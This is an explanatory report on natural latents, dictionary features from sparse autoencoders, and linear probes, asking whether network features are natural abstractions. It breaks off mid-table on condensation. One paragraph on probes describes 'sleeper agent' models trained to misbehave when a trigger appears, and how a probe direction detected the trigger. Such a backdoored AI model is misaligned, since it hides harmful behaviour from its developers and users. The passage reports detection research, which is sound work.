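# Natural latents as targets for interpretability, and whether dictionary features are natural abstractions

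## What are natural latents, dictionary features and probes?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries that a wide range of learners, including humans, will converge on. It comes from AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also matters for interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn internally. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters a training procedure adjusts, over many examples, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes concepts into it by hand, but if the hypothesis is right, a well-trained network should still contain many concepts that people already have, and researchers should be able to find them by looking inside.

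Interpretability researchers extract candidate concepts from networks mostly with two tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal states into a large set of reusable directions. A probe searches those states for one concept that a person named in advance. Asking whether these concepts are natural, in the sense of the natural abstraction hypothesis, takes some probability theory and machine learning.

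### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis in a post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*, and split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
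- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

The standard example is a gas. An engineer who wants to predict how a gas will affect the machine around it needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but can ignore the positions and velocities of individual molecules. Wentworth attributes this to chaos. Suppose balls bounce around a box without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, but any uncertainty about where the balls started, however small, grows with each collision until the starting positions are useless for prediction. Only the three fixed quantities remain useful, and they are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

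Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and hopes to prove theorems about convergence. A follow-up experiment, which a commenter on the post summarised, simulated a web of random variables with randomly chosen connections. For two distant regions of 110 variables each, the information in one that was relevant to the other had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability in a toy world, but it provides almost no evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random web of variables.

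Several readers of the post doubted the stronger interpretations. One pointed out that cultures, and even academic fields, arrive at different abstractions although human brains are much alike. This reader also proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good low-dimensional summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that each phenomenon has one natural summary that humans and machines will share. Another suggested that "tree" is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", because the human idea of justice probably depends on evolved social instincts as well as on anything in the outside world.

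Wentworth answered that different minds may well use different natural abstractions. People who have never encountered snow, for example, will have no concept of it. But he holds that the space of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another. Pointing roughly at a concept is then enough to pick it out, which would explain how one person can learn another's word from a few examples. Evidence from networks could count against this claim. If two analyses of the same network kept producing slightly different versions of the same concept, either the concept would not be discrete or the method would be at fault.

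### Natural latents

The hypothesis as stated so far is informal. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the broad hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions as redundant information. This distinction matters because the mathematics could be wrong or too narrow even if the broad hypothesis is true.

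*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more recent version of the mathematics. It starts from a latent variable, which is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model of the world uses to explain observations. The bias of a loaded die is a latent variable, because a gambler sees only the rolls and infers the bias from them. X₁, …, Xₙ denote the observables and Λ denotes the latent variable. A natural latent is a Λ that meets two conditions.

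The first is mediation. The observables are independent of one another once the value of Λ is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

Whatever the observables have in common, Λ accounts for it. Somebody who already knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.

The other condition is redundancy. Anyone can work out Λ, nearly exactly, from any one of the observables alone:

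H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing Xᵢ. When ε is zero, Λ is an exact function of each observable. Mediation can also hold approximately, meaning that the true joint distribution differs from the product above by at most ε.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions when the observables are the detailed molecular states of several well-separated chunks of the gas. Redundancy holds because measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because chaos scrambles the details, so once the temperature is known, the molecular state of one chunk is nearly useless for predicting the state of another.

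A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if every bias was equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. The majority side is therefore very nearly redundant across the two batches, but it does not mediate between them. If the first batch had 900 heads, Carol should expect roughly 900 in the second, and she couldn't predict that from knowing only that the first batch was mostly heads.

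The coin's bias has the opposite problem, at least if the observables are single flips. It mediates perfectly, since flips are independent given the bias, but one flip reveals very little about it. If Carol instead groups the flips into batches and treats each batch as an observable, each batch yields a good estimate of the bias, and the bias becomes an approximate natural latent. A variable is therefore a natural latent only over a chosen set of observables, and the sensible choice is much less obvious for a neural network than for a coin.

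Not every set of observables has a natural latent. Two observables, X₁ and X₂, have an exact one only if some quantity has the same value when computed from either observable alone, and the two are independent given that quantity. Real systems rarely meet this condition exactly, which is why the approximate versions matter. The definition is of interest for interpretability because of a theorem that, under certain conditions, a natural latent in one agent's model must be a function of the latent variables in another's.

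### Activations, directions and superposition

The networks at issue are mostly language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Most of them are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, for each position in the text, the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe how the layers build on one another. Each layer adds its own output to a running total, the residual stream:

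h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part mainly moves information between positions in the text. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at each position separately.

A single neuron, meaning a single number in one of these vectors, sometimes corresponds to one concept, but often it does not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

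The usual alternative is to look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If v is the direction for a concept and h is an activation, then the projection v·h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding some multiple of v to h should push the network's behaviour towards the concept. The familiar example comes from word vectors, where researchers found that

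king − queen ≈ man − woman

so that one "gender" direction takes a reader from either masculine word to its feminine counterpart.

How well this generalises depends on what is tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that a popular set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a larger benchmark. They conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. They also separate a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have already refuted the strong hypothesis. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle, for instance. The weak hypothesis is hard to refute because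 no single failure counts against it. A sparse autoencoder needs something between the two, which is that a sum of directions can rebuild most of an activation.

A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model clearly handles more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Superposition is the proposed explanation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as the possibility that a layer of dimension n linearly represents many more than n features. The directions for these features cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this causes interference, in which reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input.

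A small example shows why interference can be tolerable. Put three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, then reading along A gives 1 and reading along B or C gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the original strengths. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, and the same rule doesn't recover their strengths. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Most concepts are sparse in this way, since very little text is about any one of them, such as Korean grammar or HTTP requests.

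Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but so could other mechanisms. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that mixes two unrelated situations, although no features overlap in the geometric sense. Barez and colleagues accordingly class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even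 without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers run a trained model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one location. They then train the autoencoder on these activations without changing the model. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons in the MLP layer of their small model.

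For each activation h, an encoder computes one score per feature. It multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset, and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU):

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The list z is usually much longer than h. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the scores:

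ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so this formula multiplies each direction by its score, sums the results and adds a constant. The columns together are the dictionary. A dictionary feature is one of these directions, together with the encoder's rule for when the feature is active.

With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same activation, and the autoencoder needs a reason to prefer one that uses few of them. The original method adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

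loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers use it instead of directly penalising the number of active features because that number changes only in whole steps, so it gives no guidance for the small adjustments made in training. An autoencoder could reduce the L1 penalty without using fewer features by shrinking every score and lengthening every direction to compensate, so researchers typically fix each direction's length at 1. The penalty also lowers scores even when a feature is clearly present, a bias known as shrinkage.

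TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping the k largest scores for each activation and setting the others to zero, so training mainly minimises reconstruction error. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features and a k of 64, so fewer than one feature in 250 is active at a time. Other sparsity rules include BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of activations so that complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. In every case, the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and a setting that controls sparsity.

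After training, a person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description of it, such as "text in Korean". The training loss has no term for whether such a description exists, for mediation or redundancy, or for the feature's effect on the network's output. Bricken and colleagues note that because training makes no use of a feature's downstream effects, those effects can serve as a partly independent check on it. Similarly, if dictionary features do turn out to be natural latents, that will be a finding about networks and data, since nobody trained the dictionary to produce them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though similar features in separately trained models inclined them towards the former.

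Papers on sparse autoencoders often call the units "latents", and Gerasimov and colleagues use "features" and "latents" for the same objects. An autoencoder's unit is not automatically a natural latent, and whether it corresponds to one is in dispute. In this report, "latent" always means a latent variable in the statistical sense, and the units of an autoencoder are called dictionary features, or features for short. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. A dictionary feature is any unit the autoencoder learned, and it need not pass that test.

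### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a concept that people have labelled. To build a probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher labels sentences as positive or negative, records the network's activations on them, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. In a linear probe, the rule is a weighted sum of the activations h, w·h + b, and the weights w define a direction in activation space. The researcher then tests the rule on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

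An even simpler method is to average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers used it on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers took the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions like whether the model was doing something dangerous. None of this material contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a standard measure where 50% is chance. The researchers' explanation was that the two kinds of activation lie so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A probe can therefore succeed without finding the particular direction that represents its concept.

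A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of labels. In work that Lee and colleagues review, researchers trained a transformer on records of the board game Othello and used linear probes to look for the state of the board. The first probes, for black and white pieces, reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested that the network did not represent the board linearly. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, because the network encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

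An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not whether the network uses it. A complicated probe shows even less, because it may be computing the concept itself from other information. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

Researchers can use a probe to find a concept only if somebody has thought to label it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterward what each one represents. Some features may correspond to concepts nobody was looking for, but there is no guarantee that any will match the concept a researcher cares about.

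### Two claims to test

Two claims connect these tools to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The stronger claim is that dictionary features and probe directions track natural latents, which are variables that satisfy mediation and redundancy over some reasonable set of observables. The weaker claim is that many human concepts match something inside the network, and that researchers can find those matches.

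A feature might have a clear description in English and still be one arbitrary way among many of dividing up the activations. A network might also contain a natural latent that no human language has a word for.

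## Why would natural latents tell us what to look for inside a network?

There are endlessly many ways to divide a network's activations into parts, so a researcher needs a reason to prefer one. Wentworth thinks the field has mostly chosen units for convenience. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he lists neurons, low-rank pieces of weight matrices and directions in activation space as units that people picked because they are simple to measure. He objects with the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of things into which a mind divides the world. On his account, a researcher who picks the wrong unit should expect to see polysemantic neurons. He compares this to modelling a network as a decision tree. The tree has to be enormous to fit, and the modeller concludes that the network is too complicated to understand, when the problem is that a decision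 tree was a bad choice of model. Superposition gave researchers a reason to move from neurons to directions, but Wentworth's complaint applies to directions as well.

He proposes taking the units from the world that the network learned about instead of having people choose them. In a post arguing for this, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, he and Lorell distinguish two kinds of interpretability. The conceptually easier kind reduces a network to a simpler circuit that does the same job. The harder kind matches structures inside the network to things outside it, particularly things for which people have concepts. They think most of the value for alignment lies in the harder kind. People's preferences are about latent variables in their models of the world, such as friends, trees and pantomimes, rather than about quantum fields. A developer who wants an AI system to pursue what people care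 about therefore has to find the system's own version of those concepts. A simplified circuit could reproduce the network's behaviour exactly without showing the developer which part represents trees.

*Natural Abstractions* accepts the goal but disputes the split. It argues that researchers usually understand a network's inputs, so they can test guesses about what an internal activation means by tracing how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth answers that a network already is a circuit with known inputs, and that if this were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He grants that the approach has worked for small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in images, but thinks it stops working as circuits grow.

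### A mediator determines any redundant variable

A person and a network could agree on every prediction and still have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell trace this worry to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the idea that theories with radically different contents can make the same testable predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem covers a case where agreement on predictions does constrain what is inside.

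Suppose there are two observables, X₁ and X₂, and two latent variables, M and R. M is a mediator, meaning X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. R is redundant, meaning X₁ and X₂ each determine R on their own. The theorem is that M then determines R.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant variable is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, where the observables are small patches of the bicycle. Any one patch reveals the colour. If someone knew M but couldn't tell whether the bicycle was red or blue, looking at one patch would tell them the colour of another. The first patch would then contain information about the second that M did not, so M would not be a mediator. Anyone who knows a mediator must therefore know the colour.

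In symbols, redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of M allows only one value of R.

The result survives approximation. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R remain after seeing either observable, then

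H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

For Carol's coin, ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so by the theorem, every other mediator determines it and it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other.

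Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice has a latent variable that mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob might use X₁ itself, which is trivially a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Or he might use X₂. Alice gets her guarantee only if she can compute her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So her variable must be a natural latent, unless she knows more about how Bob's model works.

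### The die and the neural net

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob each learn to predict the same list of numbers. Alice models them as rolls of one biased die and Bob uses a complicated neural net, but they make the same predictions. The observables are the first 100 numbers and the next 100. The die's bias, meaning the probabilities of its six faces, mediates between the two batches, and each batch alone gives a reasonable estimate of it.

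The estimate is only approximate. If a die lands on six a sixth of the time, the share of sixes will typically be off by nearly 4 percentage points in 100 rolls and by a little over 1 in 1,000. The natural latent is therefore the bias rounded to a limited precision. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* includes the same qualification for batches of 1,000 rolls. Coarser rounding makes the bias easier to recover from one batch, but it leaves more of the correlation between the batches unexplained.

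Suppose a researcher finds activations in Bob's net that mediate between the batches. By the theorem, these activations must encode the bias, but they may encode other things too. For example, they might hold the exact count of each face in the first 100 rolls. The counts mediate because, once they are known, the order of the rolls doesn't help predict the next batch. Anyone can estimate the bias from the counts, but they also contain chance details of the first batch, such as whether it had 17 sixes or 16.

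Suppose instead that the researcher finds activations that can be estimated precisely from either batch alone. Then the bias must contain nearly all the information in those activations, though they may contain less than the bias does. Wentworth and Lorell imagine activations that encode only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. The exact counts would fail this test, since nobody can work out the number of sixes in the first batch from the second.

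If activations pass both tests, they and the bias approximately determine each other. The researcher can then identify the activations with what Alice calls "the bias of the die" without reverse-engineering any of the net's computation. The tests use only the rolls and the activations, so unlike a probe, they don't require labeled examples.

A researcher using natural latents could start with two parts of the world, work out what they share, and then look for activations that stand in the same statistical relation to both. Researchers usually start instead with a neuron or a direction and ask what it responds to.

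The result about mediators is weaker than it looks, because a complete copy of the first batch is a mediator, as Bob's option of using X₁ shows. The earliest layer of a network holds such a copy, spread over the positions of the input, so it "encodes the bias" before the network has computed anything. A small mediator would be much more informative, but a transformer needn't have one. Attention gives it access to every earlier position when it predicts the next token, so no single activation vector has to contain everything that the first half of a text implies about the second.

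### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observables in question, but they can disagree about everything else and can have learned from different sources. A network trained on far more text than any person has read could still meet this condition, as long as the researcher picks a part of the world about which the network and the person make the same predictions.

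In practice a person and a network will agree only approximately in their predictions, and the theory doesn't guarantee that their natural latents will then be similar. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, but allows a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the output is unrelated noise. The other agent has these two probabilities reversed. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Yet for the first agent the whole million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of roughly a billionth of a bit, while for the second the natural latent is empty, because the input and output have nothing in common.

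One commenter on the post replied that these agents really do live in different worlds, and that slightly different training sets are unlikely to push two learners apart in this way. That is probably right, but an agent with the wrong belief about the channel incurs the 50 bits of extra prediction error only once, because it then updates. Spread over two million bits of data, those 50 bits would barely change the average error, so a researcher who checked for agreement by comparing average errors could miss a disagreement of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If they construct the latent variable by redrawing each observable at random given the others, they can prove a limit on how far two agents' versions differ. They call the limit mediocre because it gets looser as the number of observables grows.

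Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to split the world into observables, because the split affects which information is redundant. In an example from *Natural Abstractions*, two particles are on a line, and either both are to the left of zero or both are to the right. If the observables are the two positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

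Wentworth replies that physics is local, so patches of space and time are the obvious observables, and no sensible learner would start from variables that mix several distant patches. His critics remained doubtful, since a centre of mass does mix distant patches and still seems a reasonable variable to use. Whoever is right about physics, text has no such obvious patches. Two halves of a document, two documents on one subject and two sentences with the same grammar have different things in common, so what the researcher looks for would depend on which pair they chose.

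Finally, a natural latent has to exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect to ground most everyday concepts, such as cars, trees, rolling and orangeness, in natural latents, but only as more complicated structures made from several of them. Even for a simple clustering problem, they were experimenting with two sets of latent variables, each natural over different observables given the other. They call the bare conditions a fairly low-level tool. A reader of Wentworth's later work complained that it lumps particular objects, such as one rigid body, together with categories, such as trees in general. The complaint has some merit, because the two require different observables. The observables for a single tree might be its branches, while those for the category would have to be many separate trees.

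Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a compact version of it. It shows only that if some activations mediate, they encode the bias. *Natural Abstractions* pointed out in 2023 that no theorem yet showed that learning systems converge on the same abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect this convergence. One is that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow bottleneck will tend to represent it. Another is that it is the largest redundant variable, so a system whose reasoning has to hold up when any one input is unreliable will tend to track it. Both are plausible guesses about training. Experiments on networks could support them, but a network trained on human writing might share human concepts simply because it learned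 from that writing.

### Information without a format

Even if all these conditions hold and the researcher knows that a set of activations contains the bias of the die, the bias may still be very hard to read. Entropy doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract information. *Natural Abstractions* gives the extreme case of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but in practice no one can recover it.

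Much milder cases also cause trouble for dictionaries and probes. A network could store the chance of a six as a distance along one direction, an angle on part of a circle, or a complicated pattern across a thousand neurons, and the theorem applies equally to all three. The network trained on Othello games is a real example. Whether a piece is black and whether it is "mine" are the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but linear probes could read one far more accurately than the other.

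The theorem also doesn't separate a natural latent into parts. *Natural Abstractions* uses the example of a rotating gear, whose rotational speed and temperature are both redundant because any small patch of the gear is enough to estimate either one. But any weighted sum of the two is redundant as well. Two different weighted sums contain the same information as speed and temperature, since anyone who knows both sums can solve for the originals. By the theorem's standard, a dictionary with one feature for speed and one for temperature would therefore be no better than a dictionary with a feature for each weighted sum. This is a serious limitation, because the purpose of a dictionary is to find the right individual features.

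Using more than one set of observables partly solves this problem. For an electronic circuit, Wentworth and Lorell look for components of the overall summary that are natural over different physical chunks, and so separate it into particular wires and transistors. A similar approach might separate the gear's temperature from its speed. The oil around the gear has the same temperature but not the same speed, while a second gear that meshes with it turns at a related speed but may be hotter or colder. Separating the two quantities still wouldn't show whether the network gives each one its own direction.

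People who train sparse autoencoders deal with this by assuming that the network builds each activation as a sum of a few directions. The theory of natural latents provides no evidence for or against that assumption.

### The territory-first and mind-first routes

Wentworth similarly writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that natural latents reveal a lot about what information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how to represent it. He lists which representations are natural as an open problem, and divides the remaining work into two routes.

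The territory-first route is to study physical systems and work out what makes some summaries of them better than others. The main example is a gas, because chaos leaves the same few quantities useful to any observer, whether human, alien or machine. Most of the results so far come from this route. An early one, the telephone theorem, is that information that travels far or lasts a long time must be approximately conserved. The work on natural latents adds that such information must be redundant, since an observer can recover it from many times and places. If it also mediates, it is all the information that travels that far or lasts that long.

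The conditions for a natural latent might identify pressure and temperature as variables that belong in a gas law, but they don't supply the law. Wentworth would also like to know why scientists and engineers so often describe systems with diagrams of parts joined by lines, and whether every natural abstraction has that form. One commenter suspected that the reason is the limits of human minds, not the structure of the systems. On this view, people can't follow too many interacting causes at once, so they draw diagrams only of things that are simple enough, and nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C.

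In the mind-first route, researchers would start by training networks of several designs on data from the physical world, preferably images or video. They would then work out what each network represents and in what format, and look for regularities. Ideally they would learn how patterns in the data come to be laid out inside a network without first knowing what the patterns are. They could then use networks to discover natural abstractions in the world.

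This second route would address the format problem directly, but Wentworth considers it much less developed. He thinks it will probably need singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning based on the geometry of the solutions that fit the data. But he thinks the theory doesn't answer the central question of how structure in the environment ends up represented in the network. A commenter agreed that the theory is a useful first step towards the right mental picture, but thought it misses much of how real networks learn. In its basic form, it describes an idealised learner that considers every possible parameter setting, whereas real training makes many small local adjustments and may never reach some good solutions.

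Wentworth also mentions commutative diagrams, which require two different sequences of operations to give the same result. He writes that for neural networks these have some surprising approximate solutions, including sparse activations. Developing this idea might give sparse autoencoders some theoretical justification, but he doesn't do so there.

In 2023 he hoped the two routes would eventually meet in what he called a "grand theorem", which would show that certain structures in any trained or evolved system tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment. Such a theorem would settle which units to look for in a network and which structures in a human brain match them. Two years later, he and Lorell were still looking for the next step on either route.

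In late 2023 and early 2024 they tried to skip ahead to an application, spending three to four months on an image editor meant to work by changing natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped that these edits would match human concepts better than existing methods did, so that a user could, for instance, move one person's head. Wentworth reports in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) that the editor did not work very well. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because they deliberately took the easiest and crudest option at every step. They also got little useful feedback from the failure, and came to regard the whole project as a major mistake.

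In the same update, Wentworth argued that nobody can say anything useful about a network's representations without a decent account of the kinds of patterns in the environment that the network represents. A year later, he described the mind-first route as a bet that researchers can make progress by studying the representations before the patterns.

Wentworth also thinks that interpretability researchers are wrong to focus on language models and should mostly study image networks. He argues that a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" is only distantly related to facts about humans and dogs, while an image generator has to handle the lower-level patterns that make up a dog. Some commenters thought he had this backwards, because text, unlike a grid of pixels, is already divided into concepts that people understand. If Wentworth is right, dictionaries trained on language models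 are not well suited to testing his theory, even though most of the available evidence comes from them. He accepts that sparse features are a pattern that comes up often in the environment, but thinks they are probably far from a complete catalogue of the patterns that matter.

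## Do dictionary features meet the conditions for a natural latent?

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is computed separately for each activation, and it is low when a few features are enough to reconstruct that activation. Mediation and redundancy concern how several parts of the world are related, which no single activation can show.

Researchers often discard the evidence about those relations before training starts. In the comparisons that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports, the standard designs train on individual tokens in shuffled order, so the loss is the same whether two activations came from one sentence or from two different books. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes this as an implicit assumption that features are independent across positions. Real text violates this assumption. In a sentence about Harry Potter, for example, the activations at successive words share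 many attributes, and one would look for a natural latent over the words among those shared attributes.

Sparse reconstruction can also succeed without finding any structure. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine an infinitely wide dictionary with only one feature active at a time. It could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a feature for each possible one, but they call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They therefore also checked whether their dictionaries' features included concepts they expected the model to have, whether simple explanations fitted the features, and whether removing a feature affected only a few of the model's outputs. None of these checks compares what different parts of a text reveal about a feature.

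### Animals and tools

Suppose a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three tokens is then chosen independently from that topic's two words, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The observables are the three tokens. Each token has 2 bits of entropy, and any two tokens share 1 bit, which is the topic.

The topic is an exact natural latent. Any one token reveals it, so redundancy holds with no error. Given the topic, the word at token 1 doesn't help predict the word at token 2, so mediation does too.

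Now take a feature that fires when token 1 is "dog". Token 1 determines it completely, but token 2 does not. If token 2 is a tool word, the feature must be off. If token 2 is an animal word, token 1 is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The two cases are equally common, so on average

H(feature | token 2) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bits

The feature has only 0.81 bits of entropy, so token 2 removes well under half of the uncertainty about it. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, the corresponding error was 0.058 bits.

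Mediation fails as well. When the feature is on, the topic must be animals, and tokens 1 and 2 have nothing further in common. When it is off, as it is three quarters of the time, token 1 is "cat", "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability. The topic is then animals with probability 1/3 and tools with probability 2/3, which is 0.918 bits of uncertainty, and the two tokens still share all of it:

I(token 1; token 2 | feature) = ¼ · 0 + ¾ · 0.918 ≈ 0.69 bits

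So the feature accounts for less than a third of the single bit that the tokens share.

A dictionary would probably have features for the other words too. Together, the four features for the possible first words mediate perfectly, because the first word determines the topic. But they aren't redundant, because token 2 reveals the topic but not which of its two words came first. The redundancy error is therefore 1 bit. Like the exact counts of die rolls, the four features contain chance details of one observable along with the natural latent. The topic is still easy to get from the dictionary. For example, the topic is animals whenever the "cat" or "dog" feature is on. But the natural latent corresponds to a group of features, and the dictionary doesn't indicate which features belong to the group.

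A sparsity penalty can favour this arrangement even when the network represents the topic separately. Suppose the activation at token 1 is the sum of a topic vector and a word vector, and that all topic and word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A dictionary with separate features for topics and words would have two active features at a time, with scores that add up to 2. A dictionary with one feature per word, each pointing along the sum of the word's vector and its topic's vector, would have one active feature with a score of √2, or about 1.4. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second is sparser and has no feature for the topic.

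### Condensation

The example has one shared variable that concerns every token. Real text has many shared variables, and most concern only a sentence, a paragraph or a few scattered words. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with this by associating each concept with the observables it concerns.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks keep the information needed to answer them in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, that material belongs in its own notebook with both tags, so that a visitor who asks about both subjects doesn't receive it twice. Ordinary compression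 minimises the total length of all the information, and tends to mix it together so that nobody can read any part without unpacking the whole. Condensation minimises what the clerk must fetch for each set of questions, which favours sorting the information into separate concepts.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latent variables. The tags on a latent variable are its scope. Anyone who has all the latent variables tagged with some observable must be able to rebuild that observable from them. For a question about a set A of observables, the cost is

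cost(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latent variables with broader scopes that include S)

where the sum runs over every scope S that overlaps A. The cost can never be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in A. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every A.

The rows below show the number of bits required for the animals and tools. In every row, the individual tokens are also available under their own tags, so each token can be rebuilt.

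| What is filed, and where | Token 2 | Tokens 1 and 2 | Tokens 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Nothing shared | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic, under all three tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic, under tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| "Token 1 is dog", under all three | 2.5 | 3.69 | 4.19 | 5.38 |
| The whole first word, under all three | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

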